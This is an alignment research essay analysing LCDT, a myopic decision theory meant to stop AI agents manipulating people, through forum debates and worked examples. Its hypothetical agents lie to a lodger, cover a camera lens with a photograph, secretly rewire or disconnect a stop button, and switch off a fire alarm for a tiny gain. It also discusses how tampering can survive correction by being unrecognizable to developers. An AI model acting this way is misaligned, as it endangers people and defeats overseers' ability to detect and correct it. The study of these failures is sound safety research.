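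This supports Hubinger's claim that a chain of short-term objectives can sometimes replace a long-term one. It also brings back the problem of the discouraging answer, since a forecaster could try to make its next forecast easier to predict. An LCDT agent would have no motive to do so, because it plans as if it cannot influence its own later decisions, including the next forecast. But its present forecast is only as good as the later ones it is trying to predict, and an error at any step can pass back to the start of the chain.

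## Whether the edited model contradicts itself

In the comments under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Byrnes asked how an LCDT agent can treat a person's decision as independent of its action when that action determines what the person can do. Shimi answered that the agent also averages over the person's possible action sets. The intuition is that the person already has some idea of what the agent will do, and nothing the agent does now can change that idea. Collman was also confused by this and gave an example in which the approach seems to go wrong.

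### The burned kite

An LCDT agent meets a person flying a kite. The agent can remark on the lovely day or burn the kite. The person can then move the kite left, move it right or gesticulate angrily, but if the kite has burned, they can only gesticulate. Collman set the prior probability that the agent burns the kite at 10%. Suppose also that a person who still has a kite picks each of the three options with probability 1/3.

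| | Full model, after the remark | Full model, after burning | Edited model, after either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person can fly the kite | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Moves it left | 1/3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Moves it right | 1/3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Gesticulates | 1/3 | 1 | 0.4 |

LCDT keeps the link from burning the kite to the kite's state because the kite is not an agent. When the agent considers burning the kite, the edited model therefore assigns probability 1 to the kite being ash, 0.9 to the person still being able to fly it, and 0.6 to the person flying it.

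Collman objected to only part of this model. Ignoring one's effect on a choice from given options is odd but consistent. The robot in the door example expects a person to open the door half the time whether or not it asks. It is wrong about this person, but such a person could exist. Ignoring one's effect on which options exist is inconsistent, because nobody, however strange, can fly a kite that has burned to ash. Shimi's intuition fails here too. Someone who expects the agent to burn the kite might start gesticulating early, but that expectation doesn't make the kite unavailable.

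It might seem that LCDT should cut only the first kind of influence. If S is the person's action set, the agent could let S respond to its action as in the full model and average only the choice from S:

P*(h | s) = Σ_b π(b) · P(h | s, do(D = b)).

The agent would then expect a person whose kite has burned to gesticulate, and the conflict would disappear. But it would also regain a way to control people. If it expected an overseer to approve its work with probability 0.7, it could raise that probability to 1 by making rejection impossible. LCDT has to cut both kinds of influence to remove the motive to control people.

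### Collman's dilemma

Collman argued that the problem goes far beyond kites. In any plausible model of the real world, an action with any consequences will change somebody's future options, if only slightly. Even typing a word gives people the option of reading it. An agent that believes it has no influence on anyone's options must therefore either believe that its actions do almost nothing or use a model that matches no possible world.

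Collman asked for an example in which an LCDT agent changes a person's options and still draws coherent conclusions about the combined result. Shimi replied that no such example exists and that LCDT doesn't need one, because simulating HCH doesn't require changing anybody's options. Collman answered that any action changes people's options, whether or not the task requires it.

A conflict in the edited model affects the agent's choice only if it affects the utility of the options. An HCH imitator's utility depends only on its own output and HCH's answer, so the same output will score highest even if the imitator has conflicting beliefs about what people will later do with that output.

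This defence is weaker when the imitator adjusts its own simulation of HCH and its model labels parts of that simulation as agents. Collman pointed out that an adjustment could make some result 99% likely along a path with no agent in it, while the imitator assumes a 50% probability along a path through the simulated people. The conflict would affect the answer the imitator is trying to compute. Hubinger called this "a real concern with LCDT".

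### Four replies

Shimi denied that the edited model is incoherent. The agent decides from the edited graph alone. The knowledge that nobody can fly a burned kite was part of the rule for the person's decision. Averaging removed that knowledge, so nothing in the edited graph rules out flying a burned kite.

This is mathematically correct, because a causal graph with no loops and a probability rule for every node always defines one consistent set of probabilities. But this works only because such a graph cannot represent facts about which combinations of values are possible. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) studies what happens when we add such facts. In one example, the temperature is 35 °C, which is 95 °F, and the model includes the formula that converts one scale to the other. If we set the Fahrenheit variable to 104 and leave the Celsius variable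 at 35, the model has no solution. To get one, we have to disconnect the Celsius variable from its usual cause and let the formula set it to 40.

We can add a similar constraint to the kite example, that a person can fly a kite only if it exists. The model then has no solution either if the agent burns the kite while the person's options are held fixed, so the agent can't compute a score. It can disconnect one of the two variables, as Beckers and colleagues do, but neither choice helps much. If the constraint sets the person's options, burning the kite removes the option of flying it, which is the influence LCDT was supposed to cut. If the constraint sets the state of the kite, the kite still exists in the model after the agent burns it.

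**Hubinger** was willing to accept the inconsistency. It exists only at the moment of choice and leaves the full model unchanged, and he thought the agent could still simulate HCH without being deceptive. When he asked what such an agent would do wrong, Collman gave the example of self-deletion. This case has the same structure as the kite, because in the edited model a deleted program goes on producing output. (Harmful choices that affect other people come later.)

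Holtman agreed that the model is weird but would not call it contradictory. A causal model never crashes and always computes a score for every action. Holtman expected that, in the most obvious implementation, the person in the edited model would mime after the fire, making the gestures that would move a kite left, perhaps while holding a string with nothing on the end. The scores may be bad, though, because the edited model can feed its rules combinations of inputs far outside their training data. The resulting choices could be ineffective or even dangerous.

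Holtman preferred to treat coherence as a matter of degree. The planning worlds in Holtman's own designs mostly depict the agent's computer running different software, with the physical world unchanged. That is more plausible than a person flying a missing kite, since a computer could run another program. Collman accepted that LCDT's models are coherent in their own terms, and explained that "incoherent" meant only that a model has no clear mapping back to real worlds. Both still worried about bad scores.

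Byrnes tried to make sense of the model by comparing it with the smoking lesion problem, a standard example in decision theory in which a lesion makes people more likely to smoke and to get cancer. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) quotes Arif Ahmed's version, in which smoking and cancer are uncorrelated once we fix whether someone has the lesion. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) draws a graph with arrows from the lesion to both smoking and cancer. In the version where smoking doesn't affect cancer, a CDT agent can expect smokers to get cancer more often and still see no reason to avoid smoking, because smoking doesn't give anyone the lesion.

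Byrnes suggested that an LCDT agent treats the kite in the same way. It can expect that the person won't fly the kite after it burns, but it ignores this when deciding, because in its graph the burning isn't the cause. The comparison helps separate what the agent would forecast from what it counts when choosing. But Byrnes also noted that LCDT's causal graph is wildly implausible, unlike the one in the smoking lesion problem. People can smoke without having the lesion, so the CDT agent is considering cases that could happen.

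CDT sometimes considers impossible cases. In Newcomb's problem, it holds the prediction fixed while comparing the agent's options, so if the predictor is infallible, one of those options would make the prediction wrong. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) treats Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem differently for a related reason. A reliable prediction depends, in a sense, on what the agent will do, but the lesion's effect does not depend on whether the agent smokes. LCDT is more prone to impossible cases than CDT, because an action that adds or removes an option for another agent is enough to produce one, even without an infallible predictor.

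### Equivalent graphs that lead to different choices

Collman noticed that whether the kite survives in the edited model depends on how the full model is drawn. Suppose the rule in one graph is that the kite exists unless the agent burns it, and the rule in another is that the kite exists exactly when the person could fly it. These rules are equivalent in the real world. If the agent gets 10 when the kite is gone and burning lowers its utility by 1, burning scores 9 and the remark scores 0 in both full models.

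After the cut, the two rules are no longer equivalent. Under the first rule, burning still scores 9 and the remark 0, so the agent burns the kite. Under the second, the kite has a 0.9 chance of existing whatever the agent does. Burning then scores 1 − 1 = 0 and the remark scores 1, so the agent makes the remark.

One could answer that the second graph is simply wrong, because the person can fly the kite as a result of its existing, and not the other way round. But the problem can also arise when all the arrows point the right way. Suppose the agent gets 10 if the kite's string stays clear of a power line, and burning again lowers its utility by 1. The string touches the line only if the person moves the kite left. A modeller could write the rule for the line in two ways:

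- **Rule A:** the string touches the line if the person moves the kite left and the kite is intact.
- **Rule B:** the string touches the line if the person moves the kite left.

In the full model, nobody moves a burned kite, so the extra condition in rule A makes no difference.

| | Burn | Remark | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, either rule | 9 | 6.67 | Burn |
| Edited model, rule A | 9 | 7 | Burn |
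| Edited model, rule B | 6 | 7 | Remark |

In the edited model, the person moves the kite left with probability 0.3 even after it has burned. Under rule A, this is Holtman's mime, and the line is safe. Under rule B, the kite has a 30% chance of hitting the line, even though the kite no longer exists.

The rules disagree only about what happens when someone flies a burned kite. No experiment can produce that case, so we could not choose between the rules by collecting better data. A model trained on ordinary kite-flying could learn either rule.

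Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, describe a closely related general weakness of causal graphs. Suppose X is a list of measurements, Y is their average, and Z is a later variable equal to Y plus random noise. The separate measurements add no information about Z once we know Y, and Y adds none once we know all the measurements. No causal graph can represent exactly this pattern of independence. The problem arises because X completely determines Y, much as the state of the kite determines whether the person can fly it.

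They propose describing the world as a combination of independent factors instead. Each variable then has a "history", the set of factors it depends on. The framework is a new version of finite factored sets. Shimi and Hubinger had considered moving LCDT from causal graphs to finite factored sets, but had not looked into it in detail. Hubinger also hoped these sets would help an agent break its own decisions down into smaller computations. He saw doing this as a problem for every decision theory based on CDT.

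This might stop the choice from depending on the drawing, but it would not resolve Collman's dilemma. Two variables that determine each other have the same history, so a cut defined in terms of histories would have to treat "the kite is intact" and "the person can fly the kite" alike. The agent would either keep its influence over both or lose it over both.

### Collman's repair

Collman proposed a way to remove the conflict while keeping causal graphs. The designer adds a node directly after the agent's decision for the predicted changes in other agents' future options. Anything that can be inferred from those changes, such as whether the kite still exists, then depends on the new node instead of directly on the decision. When the agent chooses, LCDT treats the new node as part of an agent and cuts the link into it.

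The node holds a prediction because the options themselves may come much later. If the person won't be able to fly the kite for another two months, an arrow from that future option to the kite's present state would run backwards in time.

In the power-line example, the new node carries no information about what the agent actually does, and it gives a 0.9 probability that the kite will be available. The kite is therefore intact with probability 0.9 after either action, and only an intact kite can move left. Burning scores 6 and the remark scores 7 under both rules. The model is consistent again, and both ways of writing it lead to the same choice.

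The drawback is that the agent now expects its attempt to burn the kite to make no difference, and it would expect the same of many useful actions. In the earlier example, a robot could switch on a voice-controlled lamp by calling out. Suppose a lit lamp adds 5 to the robot's score, calling out subtracts 1, the lamp stays off if the robot is silent, and the prior probability of calling is 0.5. Under ordinary LCDT, calling scores 4 and silence scores 0. But people can read by a lamp, so Collman's repair would make the lamp depend on the node for their predicted options. The robot would then expect the lamp to be on half the time whatever it did. Calling would score 1.5 and silence 2.5, so the robot would stay silent and the lamp would stay off.

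The repair therefore leaves us with the first half of the dilemma, in which the agent believes its actions do almost nothing. Collman worried about this too, and did not expect the repair to prevent harmful side effects. An HCH imitator might still work, as long as its utility compares its decision directly with HCH's answer. If the utility instead depended on text on a screen that people could read, the imitator might conclude that it couldn't change the text.

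### A belief or a preference

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* describes an LCDT agent as believing that it can't influence other agents. In the comments, Hubinger instead said that the agent should know that the causal chains exist, but "it just shouldn't care about that". A later summary of LCDT, written under Hubinger's guidance, developed this into a general interpretation that treats the cut as part of the agent's objective. The agent wants high utility, but not through its influence on other agents, just as a person may want to do good but not by killing someone.

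Taylor's 2016 formula stated a goal, and Farquhar and colleagues also treat their version as an objective. In their ice cream example, the agent scores the short path as though the person were still standing on it, even if it has just considered pushing that person into the river. It has no false belief about where people go when pushed. In one test, the agent had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. It collected an average reward of 1.43, although it scored only 1 under its edited objective. A standard agent, which pushes the person in on purpose, collected 10. Farquhar and colleagues did not consider their agent's lower reward a mistake, because the designers care about things that the reward leaves out.

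This interpretation answers the objection that an LCDT agent must believe something impossible. The agent can use its full model to predict that nobody will fly the burned kite, and use the edited model only to rank its actions. The interpretation also makes it less obvious that an agent would put the links back if it understood the world better.

An agent that ignores its influence on something should still be able to use evidence about it. A comment under *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* gives a case where Taylor's formula fails at this. A coin lands heads or tails, the AI makes a paperclip or a staple, and then someone presses a button if the coin landed heads. With invented payoffs, a paperclip is worth 3 if the person presses the button, a staple is worth 2 if they don't, and anything else is worth 0. An AI that sees the coin should make a paperclip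 on heads and a staple on tails, for an average of 2.5. Under Taylor's formula, the coin provides no information about the imagined button press, so the AI always makes paperclips and averages 1.5. LCDT gets this case right because the AI's decision doesn't affect the button, so there is no link to cut and the coin remains good evidence of whether the person will press it.

The preference interpretation doesn't explain the fixed prior, however. If the robot in the door example simply didn't want to benefit from influencing the person, it should still want to know what the person will do if it doesn't ask. The door then opens with probability 0.1, but with a prior of 0.5 on asking, the robot uses 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues use a default action, which fits the interpretation better. If the default is not to ask, the robot uses 0.1. In the kite example, if the default is to make the remark,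 the agent models the result of making it accurately. But when the agent considers burning the kite, it still has to combine a burned kite with a person who can fly it.

Calling the cut a preference also doesn't settle which graph to use. Rules A and B still rank the agent's two actions differently, and "don't count effects that pass through agents" has no definite meaning until someone decides what those effects are. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their own objectives have a related difficulty, because experiments generally can't identify the effects the agent is supposed to count when there is more than one time step. This happens when a variable influences the result along both a path the designer keeps and a path the designer cuts. Under rule A, the kite is such a variable, because its state affects the power line directly and also through what the person does. Designers can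 compute these effects in a simulator if they make further assumptions, but those assumptions have to cover what happens to the power line when a person is flying a kite and there is no kite.

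## Planning around people

An LCDT agent can learn how people behave, but it has no reason to ask them for help, as in the door example, or to warn them, teach them or make them a better offer, because these all work by changing what people decide.

Suppose an agent can offer 2, 5 or 8 for a spare part that is worth 10 to it. The seller never accepts 2, accepts 5 with probability 0.8 and always accepts 8. If the fixed prior makes the three offers equally likely, the seller in the edited model accepts each offer with probability 0.6.

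| Offer | Seller accepts, full model | CDT score | Seller accepts, edited model | LCDT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

A CDT agent offers 5, but an LCDT agent offers 2 and the seller refuses. The LCDT agent would offer 2 again the next day, because experience improves only the full model, which was already accurate. A prior that matched the agent's behaviour wouldn't help either, because the agent would then expect the seller to refuse every offer, so all three offers would score 0. The agent could still buy the part from a vending machine for 5, because the machine is not an agent.

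The agent also ignores unwelcome reactions. If it considers reading someone's private messages to find a free afternoon for a meeting, it doesn't count the risk that the person will be angry and switch it off. This makes it tactless, but also gives it no reason to hide what it is doing.

### Rewards from people and from sensors

In the comments under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Holtman pointed out that researchers usually test AI agents on reinforcement learning problems with many decisions, unlike most of the problems in the post. Holtman considered two such cases, which differ in where the reward comes from.

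If a person gives the reward, the agent rates every policy equally, including acting at random, just as it rated both answers equally when a person gave the approval. Suppose a person gives a cleaning robot 1 for a tidy room and 0 for an untidy one, and the prior probability of tidying is 0.3. The robot expects a reward of 0.3 whether it tidies or not. If tidying also uses battery power worth 0.01, the robot prefers to do nothing. Holtman concluded that such an agent would not respond to its reward and would be no use for economic work.

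If the reward comes from a sensor, or from software that reads one, an LCDT agent can still plan to influence its reward, as long as its model doesn't label the sensor or software as an agent. Holtman thought LCDT might perform very well in this case, with the added advantage that the agent has no incentive to manipulate bystanders.

Suppose a robot gets 10 points if a camera sees that a room is tidy. The robot can tidy the room itself, which subtracts 2 points. It can also falsely tell a lodger that the landlord is about to visit, which subtracts 0.5 points and gets the lodger to tidy the room with probability 0.9. The lodger never tidies otherwise. A CDT robot lies, because lying has an expected score of 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 and tidying scores 8. An LCDT robot with a prior of 0.5 on lying expects the lodger to tidy with probability 0.45 whatever it says. It therefore expects lying to score 4.5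 − 0.5 = 4 and tidying to score 8, so it tidies the room itself.

This favourable result holds only for a job the robot can finish in one decision, because LCDT also impairs planning over many steps. LCDT doesn't stop the robot from tampering with the camera either. The robot would cover the lens with a photograph of a tidy room if it could do so for less than 2.

### Harm in exchange for a tiny gain

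Removing the motive to manipulate people does not make an agent careful around them. Collman's objection about self-deletion applies to other people too. An LCDT agent will accept any amount of harm that affects its utility only through other people, in exchange for a tiny gain that doesn't depend on them.

Suppose a fire has started in a building. A robot can leave the alarm ringing or switch it off, which saves electricity worth 0.01 utility. The robot also gets 1,000 utility if the people inside get out. They leave with probability 0.99 if the alarm rings and 0.1 if it doesn't. In the edited model, with a prior of 0.5 on switching it off, they leave with probability 0.545 whatever the robot does.

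| | Full model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the alarm on | 990 | 545 |
| Switch it off | 100.01 | 545.01 |

The robot switches off the alarm to gain 0.01 in utility, but doing so actually lowers its utility by about 890. The robot does value human life, since its utility counts the people's escape. Raising the value of their escape from 1,000 to a billion would not change its choice, because that would add the same amount to the scores of both options.

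The robot still counts harm it can cause without influencing anyone's decisions. If its utility includes a penalty for injuries, it has a reason not to drive into people. But it has no reason to sound a horn so that they can step aside, because it plans as if it cannot influence whether they do.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish an agent that doesn't intend to influence something from one that tries to keep it unchanged. LCDT produces the first kind, so its safety depends on people being hard to harm by accident. They compare a system that is hard to harm by accident to a puzzle box, which opens when someone presses the right spots but not when someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust in this way, since most people can think critically when others try to influence them from many directions. People who rely on a fire alarm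 are much easier to harm by accident.

Some side effects also come from doing the job well. In one example, the content a user finds most interesting would also radicalize them. A recommender would show it even if it did not aim to change anyone's beliefs.

### Correcting one harm at a time

Hubinger replied, as for self-deletion, that a robot that switches off fire alarms will do so in training, where developers can see and correct the behavior.

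Collman accepted that LCDT prevents deception, but expected an LCDT agent to behave unacceptably with almost any goal in almost any environment where its side effects could hurt people.

The fire alarm shows why correction may be slow. Making the robot care more about the people doesn't work, so developers have to penalize the act itself. A penalty of 0.02 for switching off an alarm would be enough. But the robot still picks whichever option scores highest, so it may next switch off the exit signs, and then the loudspeaker that tells people which stairs to use. If a building offers twenty ways to save a little electricity that put people at risk, developers may need twenty corrections for that building alone.

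Overseers are then back to banning bad behaviours one at a time, which Shimi and Hubinger had hoped to avoid. The task is still easier than it would be with a deceptive agent. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful shortcuts, the agent would take each one in 1 situation in 10,000, and developers permanently remove each one when they first see it. After 50,000 random tests, about 7 would be left. A deceptive agent could hide all 1,000. Whether the corrections ever end depends on how many shortcuts there are and on whether removing one leads the agent to another.

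Developers could try a more general correction: a program that predicts the harm an action will do through people's reactions and immediately subtracts it from the agent's utility. If the program isn't labeled as an agent in the robot's model, the robot still counts the penalty when it plans, so it leaves the alarm on. But this gives the robot a reason to care about people's reactions again. For example, if the program subtracts points for predicted complaints, the robot can gain by hiding what it has done.

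### How an imitation goal avoids the objection

Hubinger's other answer was to give the agent the goal of imitating HCH, so that it places no value on saving electricity. If HCH would leave the alarm on with probability 0.99, the agent scores 0.99 for leaving it on and 0.01 for switching it off.

The imitator can also do things that look like cooperation. The people in HCH know that sellers refuse low offers and that alarms make people leave. If HCH would offer 5 for the spare part, the imitator offers 5, even though it plans as if the offer can't affect the seller. It can ask someone to open a door for the same reason. Its understanding of how people react comes from predicting HCH, not from its own planning.

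In a comment on the plan Hubinger posted in November 2021, Collman agreed that LCDT removes the incentives it is meant to remove, but expected it to be "too broken to do anything useful" because the agent would reason badly about any agents inside its own simulation of HCH.

Hubinger had suggested earlier that the imitator would look for a way to simulate HCH without creating agents. He thought this might be safer, but might be impossible to do efficiently. Collman replied that a simulation behaves as an agent if it responds to every input as an agent would. A test for agents broad enough to protect people should therefore count the simulation as an agent too. Collman could imagine LCDT as a useful wrapper around a simulation, but thought that most of the problems, including deception, would move into the simulation and remain unsolved.

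### Answering questions and working in a team

If these difficulties can be overcome, an HCH imitator is best suited to jobs where it only has to answer questions. An LCDT agent with its own goal could also do some work where people don't determine the result, such as designing a machine part that a simulator scores. Neither kind of work requires the agent to plan for its effect on anyone.

Many AI agents in 2026 work with people throughout a task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops during its work:

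| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

An LCDT agent sees no use in stopping to ask a person a question, because in its edited model the question can't affect whether the person answers, and the answer can't affect what the agent does later. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so an LCDT agent would lose the most by not asking on complex tasks.

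An LCDT agent could still use information that people volunteered. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of such information by removing a detail from an agent's instructions and supplying it later, without letting the agent ask. On one set of tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time if they never got the detail, and 78% of the time if they got it a tenth of the way through. By 70% of the way through, getting it no longer helped. People working with an LCDT agent would therefore have to guess early what it needed to know.

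*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki et al., 2026) tests agents on programming and database tasks that they can't complete without asking for help. Models solved 75 to 89% of the tasks when given full information. Without it, they solved almost none when they couldn't ask for help, and 4 to 24% when they could ask but had to judge when to do so. An LCDT agent trying to complete these tasks would do about as badly if it could ask for help as if it couldn't.

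Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with a reward for asking relevant questions, and it became better at both asking and completing the tasks. Another language model plays the human and judges whether each question is relevant. If an LCDT agent's utility included this judge's score, and its causal model labelled the judge as a program, the agent would have a reason to ask, but it would be asking to raise its score rather than because it expected to use the answer.

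Ordinary models also have trouble stopping to ask the user. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that every model it tested did so less often when acting than when judging proposed actions. This gap could be extreme in an LCDT agent, which could use its full model to judge correctly that another agent should ask, but never ask anything itself.

Some jobs consist mainly of influencing what people do. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) tested agents on telecom problems in which the agent and the user both have to act. The agents did significantly worse when they had to guide a user than when they worked alone. An LCDT agent would have no reason to give the user any instructions.

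Teamwork with other AI systems raises the same problem. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes agents that share channels with many people, start other agents for particular tasks and refer decisions with hard trade-offs to humans. An LCDT agent would see no benefit in giving another agent instructions. Anthropic also recommends having one agent check another's work. An LCDT agent would not try to fool the checker or satisfy it, because it plans as if it cannot influence the checker.

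An HCH imitator could join such a team by doing at each step what HCH would do in its place. If HCH would ask a question, the imitator would ask it, and the reply would be part of its input for the next prediction. But it would not ask for a detail just because knowing it would help it predict HCH better, since that benefit would come through someone's reply and its own later decision.

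## Deception that remains after the cut

LCDT removes an agent's motive to change what other people decide. Whether this removes deception depends on how deception is defined, and Shimi and Hubinger deliberately left it undefined. Researchers who use causal graphs to study games have since proposed definitions.

### Formal definitions of deception

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition with three conditions. An agent deceives someone about a claim if:

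- the agent intentionally causes that person's decision,
- the person believes the claim and it is false, and
- the agent does not believe the claim.

Under the definition, beliefs and intentions are inferred from behaviour. Someone believes a claim if they act as though they had seen that it was true, and would act differently if they had seen that it was false. Roughly, an agent intends to cause a decision if it would be content with a different policy as long as that decision would happen anyway.

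In one of their games, a player is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and can defend or retreat. An opponent sees the move and wants to attack only a weak player. The player gets 2 if no attack comes, plus 1 if its move suits its type, which for a weak player means retreating. A weak player that retreats reveals its weakness, is attacked and scores 1. If it defends, it looks like a strong player, avoids an attack and scores 2, so it bluffs. The bluff is intentional by this definition because a weak player would retreat if it knew no attack was coming.

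Sahbane and colleagues then trained a player with the method of Farquhar and colleagues, which here makes the same cut as LCDT. With the link from the player's move to the opponent's decision removed, a weak player scores 1 more by retreating than by defending, so it retreats. The cut prevents the agent from intending to cause the opponent's decision, but people can still hold false beliefs, and the agent can still know that those beliefs are false.

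In their other game, the player can gain only by influencing what an opponent bets on, so it learned nothing once the link was removed. An alternative called shielding starts from a policy known to be honest and adopts a better one only after checking, in every possible situation, that the new policy does not deceive. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. This is some evidence for targeting deception directly, which Shimi and Hubinger had thought too difficult. But the games last a single step and the opponent's policy is fixed. Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that checking every situation might be impossible in larger problems.

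*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) had earlier proposed a broader definition of deception that does not require intention. In one example, an AI gets a utility of 1 for accurately predicting whether a diamond is in a vault. It gives its prediction as coordinates so precise that the human can't understand them and has to guess. The definition counts this as deception, although the AI gains nothing from the human's confusion. LCDT would not prevent it. Because the AI's utility doesn't depend on what the human decides, an LCDT agent would give the same answer as a CDT agent.

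### Changing what a choice does

An agent can also leave a person's choice alone and change the effect of that choice. In the comments under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Collman gives the example of an agent that rewires two buttons so that each does what the other used to do. LCDT cuts the agent's link to the person's choice of button, but not the agent's link to the wiring.

Suppose an inspector presses one button to ship a machine or another to scrap it, and wants to scrap it with probability 0.8. The agent gets 10 if the machine ships. It can rewire the buttons, which lowers its payoff by 1. The inspector has an even chance of noticing the rewiring and, if so, presses whichever button now has the intended effect. The agent can also hide the rewiring completely, which lowers its payoff by another 0.5. If the fixed prior makes the agent's three options equally likely, the inspector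 in the edited model presses the "scrap" button with probability 0.7.

| | CDT score | LCDT score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the buttons alone | 2 | 3 |
| Rewire them openly | 4 | 6 |
| Rewire them and hide it | 6.5 | 5.5 |

A CDT agent rewires the buttons and hides the change, while an LCDT agent rewires them openly, because hiding the change could help only by affecting which button the inspector presses. The inspector still has an even chance of being fooled, but this isn't deception under the three-condition definition. The agent doesn't intend to cause the inspector's choice, since it would rewire the buttons even if the inspector were certain to press "scrap".

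Shimi's first reaction was similar. He called the rewiring "myopic defection" instead of deception, because the agent would do it in front of any overseer. Collman agreed that the agent would make no effort to hide the rewiring.

Collman worried mainly about what happens after developers start correcting the agent. Suppose there are 100 ways to tamper with a machine, and developers would recognize 95 of them on sight. Correction removes those 95 and leaves the five they wouldn't recognize. Extra testing helps with a flaw that appears rarely, but not with one that developers see and fail to recognize. They could end up with an agent that tampers only in ways they can't recognize, even though it never tried to hide anything.

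The agent could also wire both buttons to ship the machine. If this also subtracts 1 from the score, the plan scores 9 under either rule, whatever the prior. So an LCDT agent may have a reason to disconnect a stop button on a production line, though it has no reason to talk someone out of pressing it.

A later summary of LCDT discussed forbidding the agent to influence anything downstream of another agent, but its author doubted this would work, partly because it would stop the robot in the door example from forcing the door. The author also suggested having the agent tell people when it changes their surroundings, but worried that these messages could become another way to manipulate them.

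### Exploiting what people already expect

In the same comments, Holtman gave the example of a footballer agent shooting against a human goalkeeper. The agent is better at kicking to the left. The goalkeeper expects a left kick and moves left, so the agent kicks right. Holtman argued that this is a form of deception that LCDT should prevent.

Holtman first explained the agent's choice by the prior that LCDT uses to fill in the goalkeeper's decision. Another participant pointed out that this was a mistake, and Holtman agreed. The goalkeeper has to move before seeing the kick, so the kick has no effect on that decision. LCDT therefore has no link to cut and doesn't use the prior, and the agent chooses exactly as a CDT agent would. The cut matters only if the kicker and goalkeeper play repeatedly and the goalkeeper learns from earlier kicks.

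Suppose the agent takes one kick in a friendly match, where a goal is worth 1, and another in a final, where a goal is worth 10. The chances of scoring are:

| | Goalkeeper moves left | Goalkeeper moves right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick left | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Kick right | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the friendly, the goalkeeper is equally likely to move either way. In the final, the goalkeeper moves to the side the agent chose in the friendly.

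A CDT agent kicks right in the friendly, although this lowers its chance of scoring from 0.725 to 0.5. The goalkeeper then moves right in the final, and the agent kicks left with a 0.95 chance of scoring. Its expected total is 0.5 + 9.5 = 10, compared with 0.725 + 8 = 8.725 if it kicks left in the friendly. An LCDT agent plans as if the friendly can't affect the final, so it kicks left in the friendly. By the final, the goalkeeper expects another left kick, and the agent kicks right.

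LCDT therefore removes the motive to create a false expectation, but not the motive to exploit one. Holtman noted that "deception" usually means doing both, so others might not count this example as deception. The participant who found the mistake didn't, since the agent was openly showing what it wanted. It also isn't deception under the definition used by Sahbane and colleagues, because the kick in the final doesn't cause the goalkeeper's decision. Still, a goalkeeper who saw only the two kicks might well think the first was a trick.

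Holtman also proposed refilling the goalkeeper's decisions with a random prior, which would remove the advantage of doing something unexpected. This change can matter if the agent chooses one side for a whole season and the goalkeeper learns which. With a prior of 0.8 on kicking left, the edited goalkeeper moves left 80% of the time. The agent chooses right and expects to score with probability 0.68, but once the goalkeeper has learned, it scores only 20% of the time. With a prior of 0.5, the agent chooses left and scores 50% of the time after the goalkeeper has learned. It would score more often by mixing its kicks, but an LCDT agent has no reason to do so because it ignores the goalkeeper's ability to learn from its choice.

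### People without a label

The rewired buttons and the goalkeeper are examples of gaps that remain even when every agent is labelled correctly. A missing label is worse, because it brings back ordinary deception. In the earlier example of the tidy room, an LCDT robot tidies the room itself because it expects a lie to have no effect on the lodger. But its model might instead represent the lodger as a chain of mechanical parts, in which sound moves the eardrum, nerves fire and muscles contract. If none of these parts has an agent label, LCDT cuts nothing, and the robot lies as a CDT robot would.

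*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* acknowledges that all of LCDT's guarantees disappear if the labels are wrong in this way. Holtman was more optimistic and thought even imperfect labelling would suppress some manipulation. Either view can be right, depending on who lacks a label. If a model labels nine of ten overseers, the agent has no motive to mislead those nine, but those labels help little if the tenth alone decides whether to deploy the agent.

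A very coarse model can also leave people out. If it has a node for a share price but none for the traders, an LCDT agent can plan to move the price by spreading a false rumour.

A third kind of missing label involves programs that stand in for people. Suppose a program scores an agent's reports by predicting whether a reader would approve of them. It learned from past readers, who approved 90% of flattering but misleading reports and 70% of honest ones. The program is not an agent, so LCDT leaves the link to its score in place, and the agent writes misleading reports. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found this problem in Everitt and colleagues' proposal to reward a recommender for predicted clicks. If the predictions are based on users' responses to earlier recommendations, the recommender can still adapt to how its posts change people's opinions. The proposal's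 diagram doesn't show this influence because it comes through the way the predictor was built.

### Proposals for finding agents

Shimi and Hubinger suggested three ways to get the labels. The simplest is to hope that a learned model already has a concept of an agent. They thought this was likely for large language models, which have to reproduce many texts about people and their intentions. But a model that has the concept may not apply it to every person it represents.

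They also suggested training the agent to imitate how people attribute beliefs and goals to things. People tend to see too many agents instead of too few, so the errors should mostly be on the safe side, but they can still lead the agent to make worse decisions. If the model labels the vending machine in the earlier example as an agent, the LCDT agent expects to get its spare part equally often whether it pays or not, so it doesn't pay.

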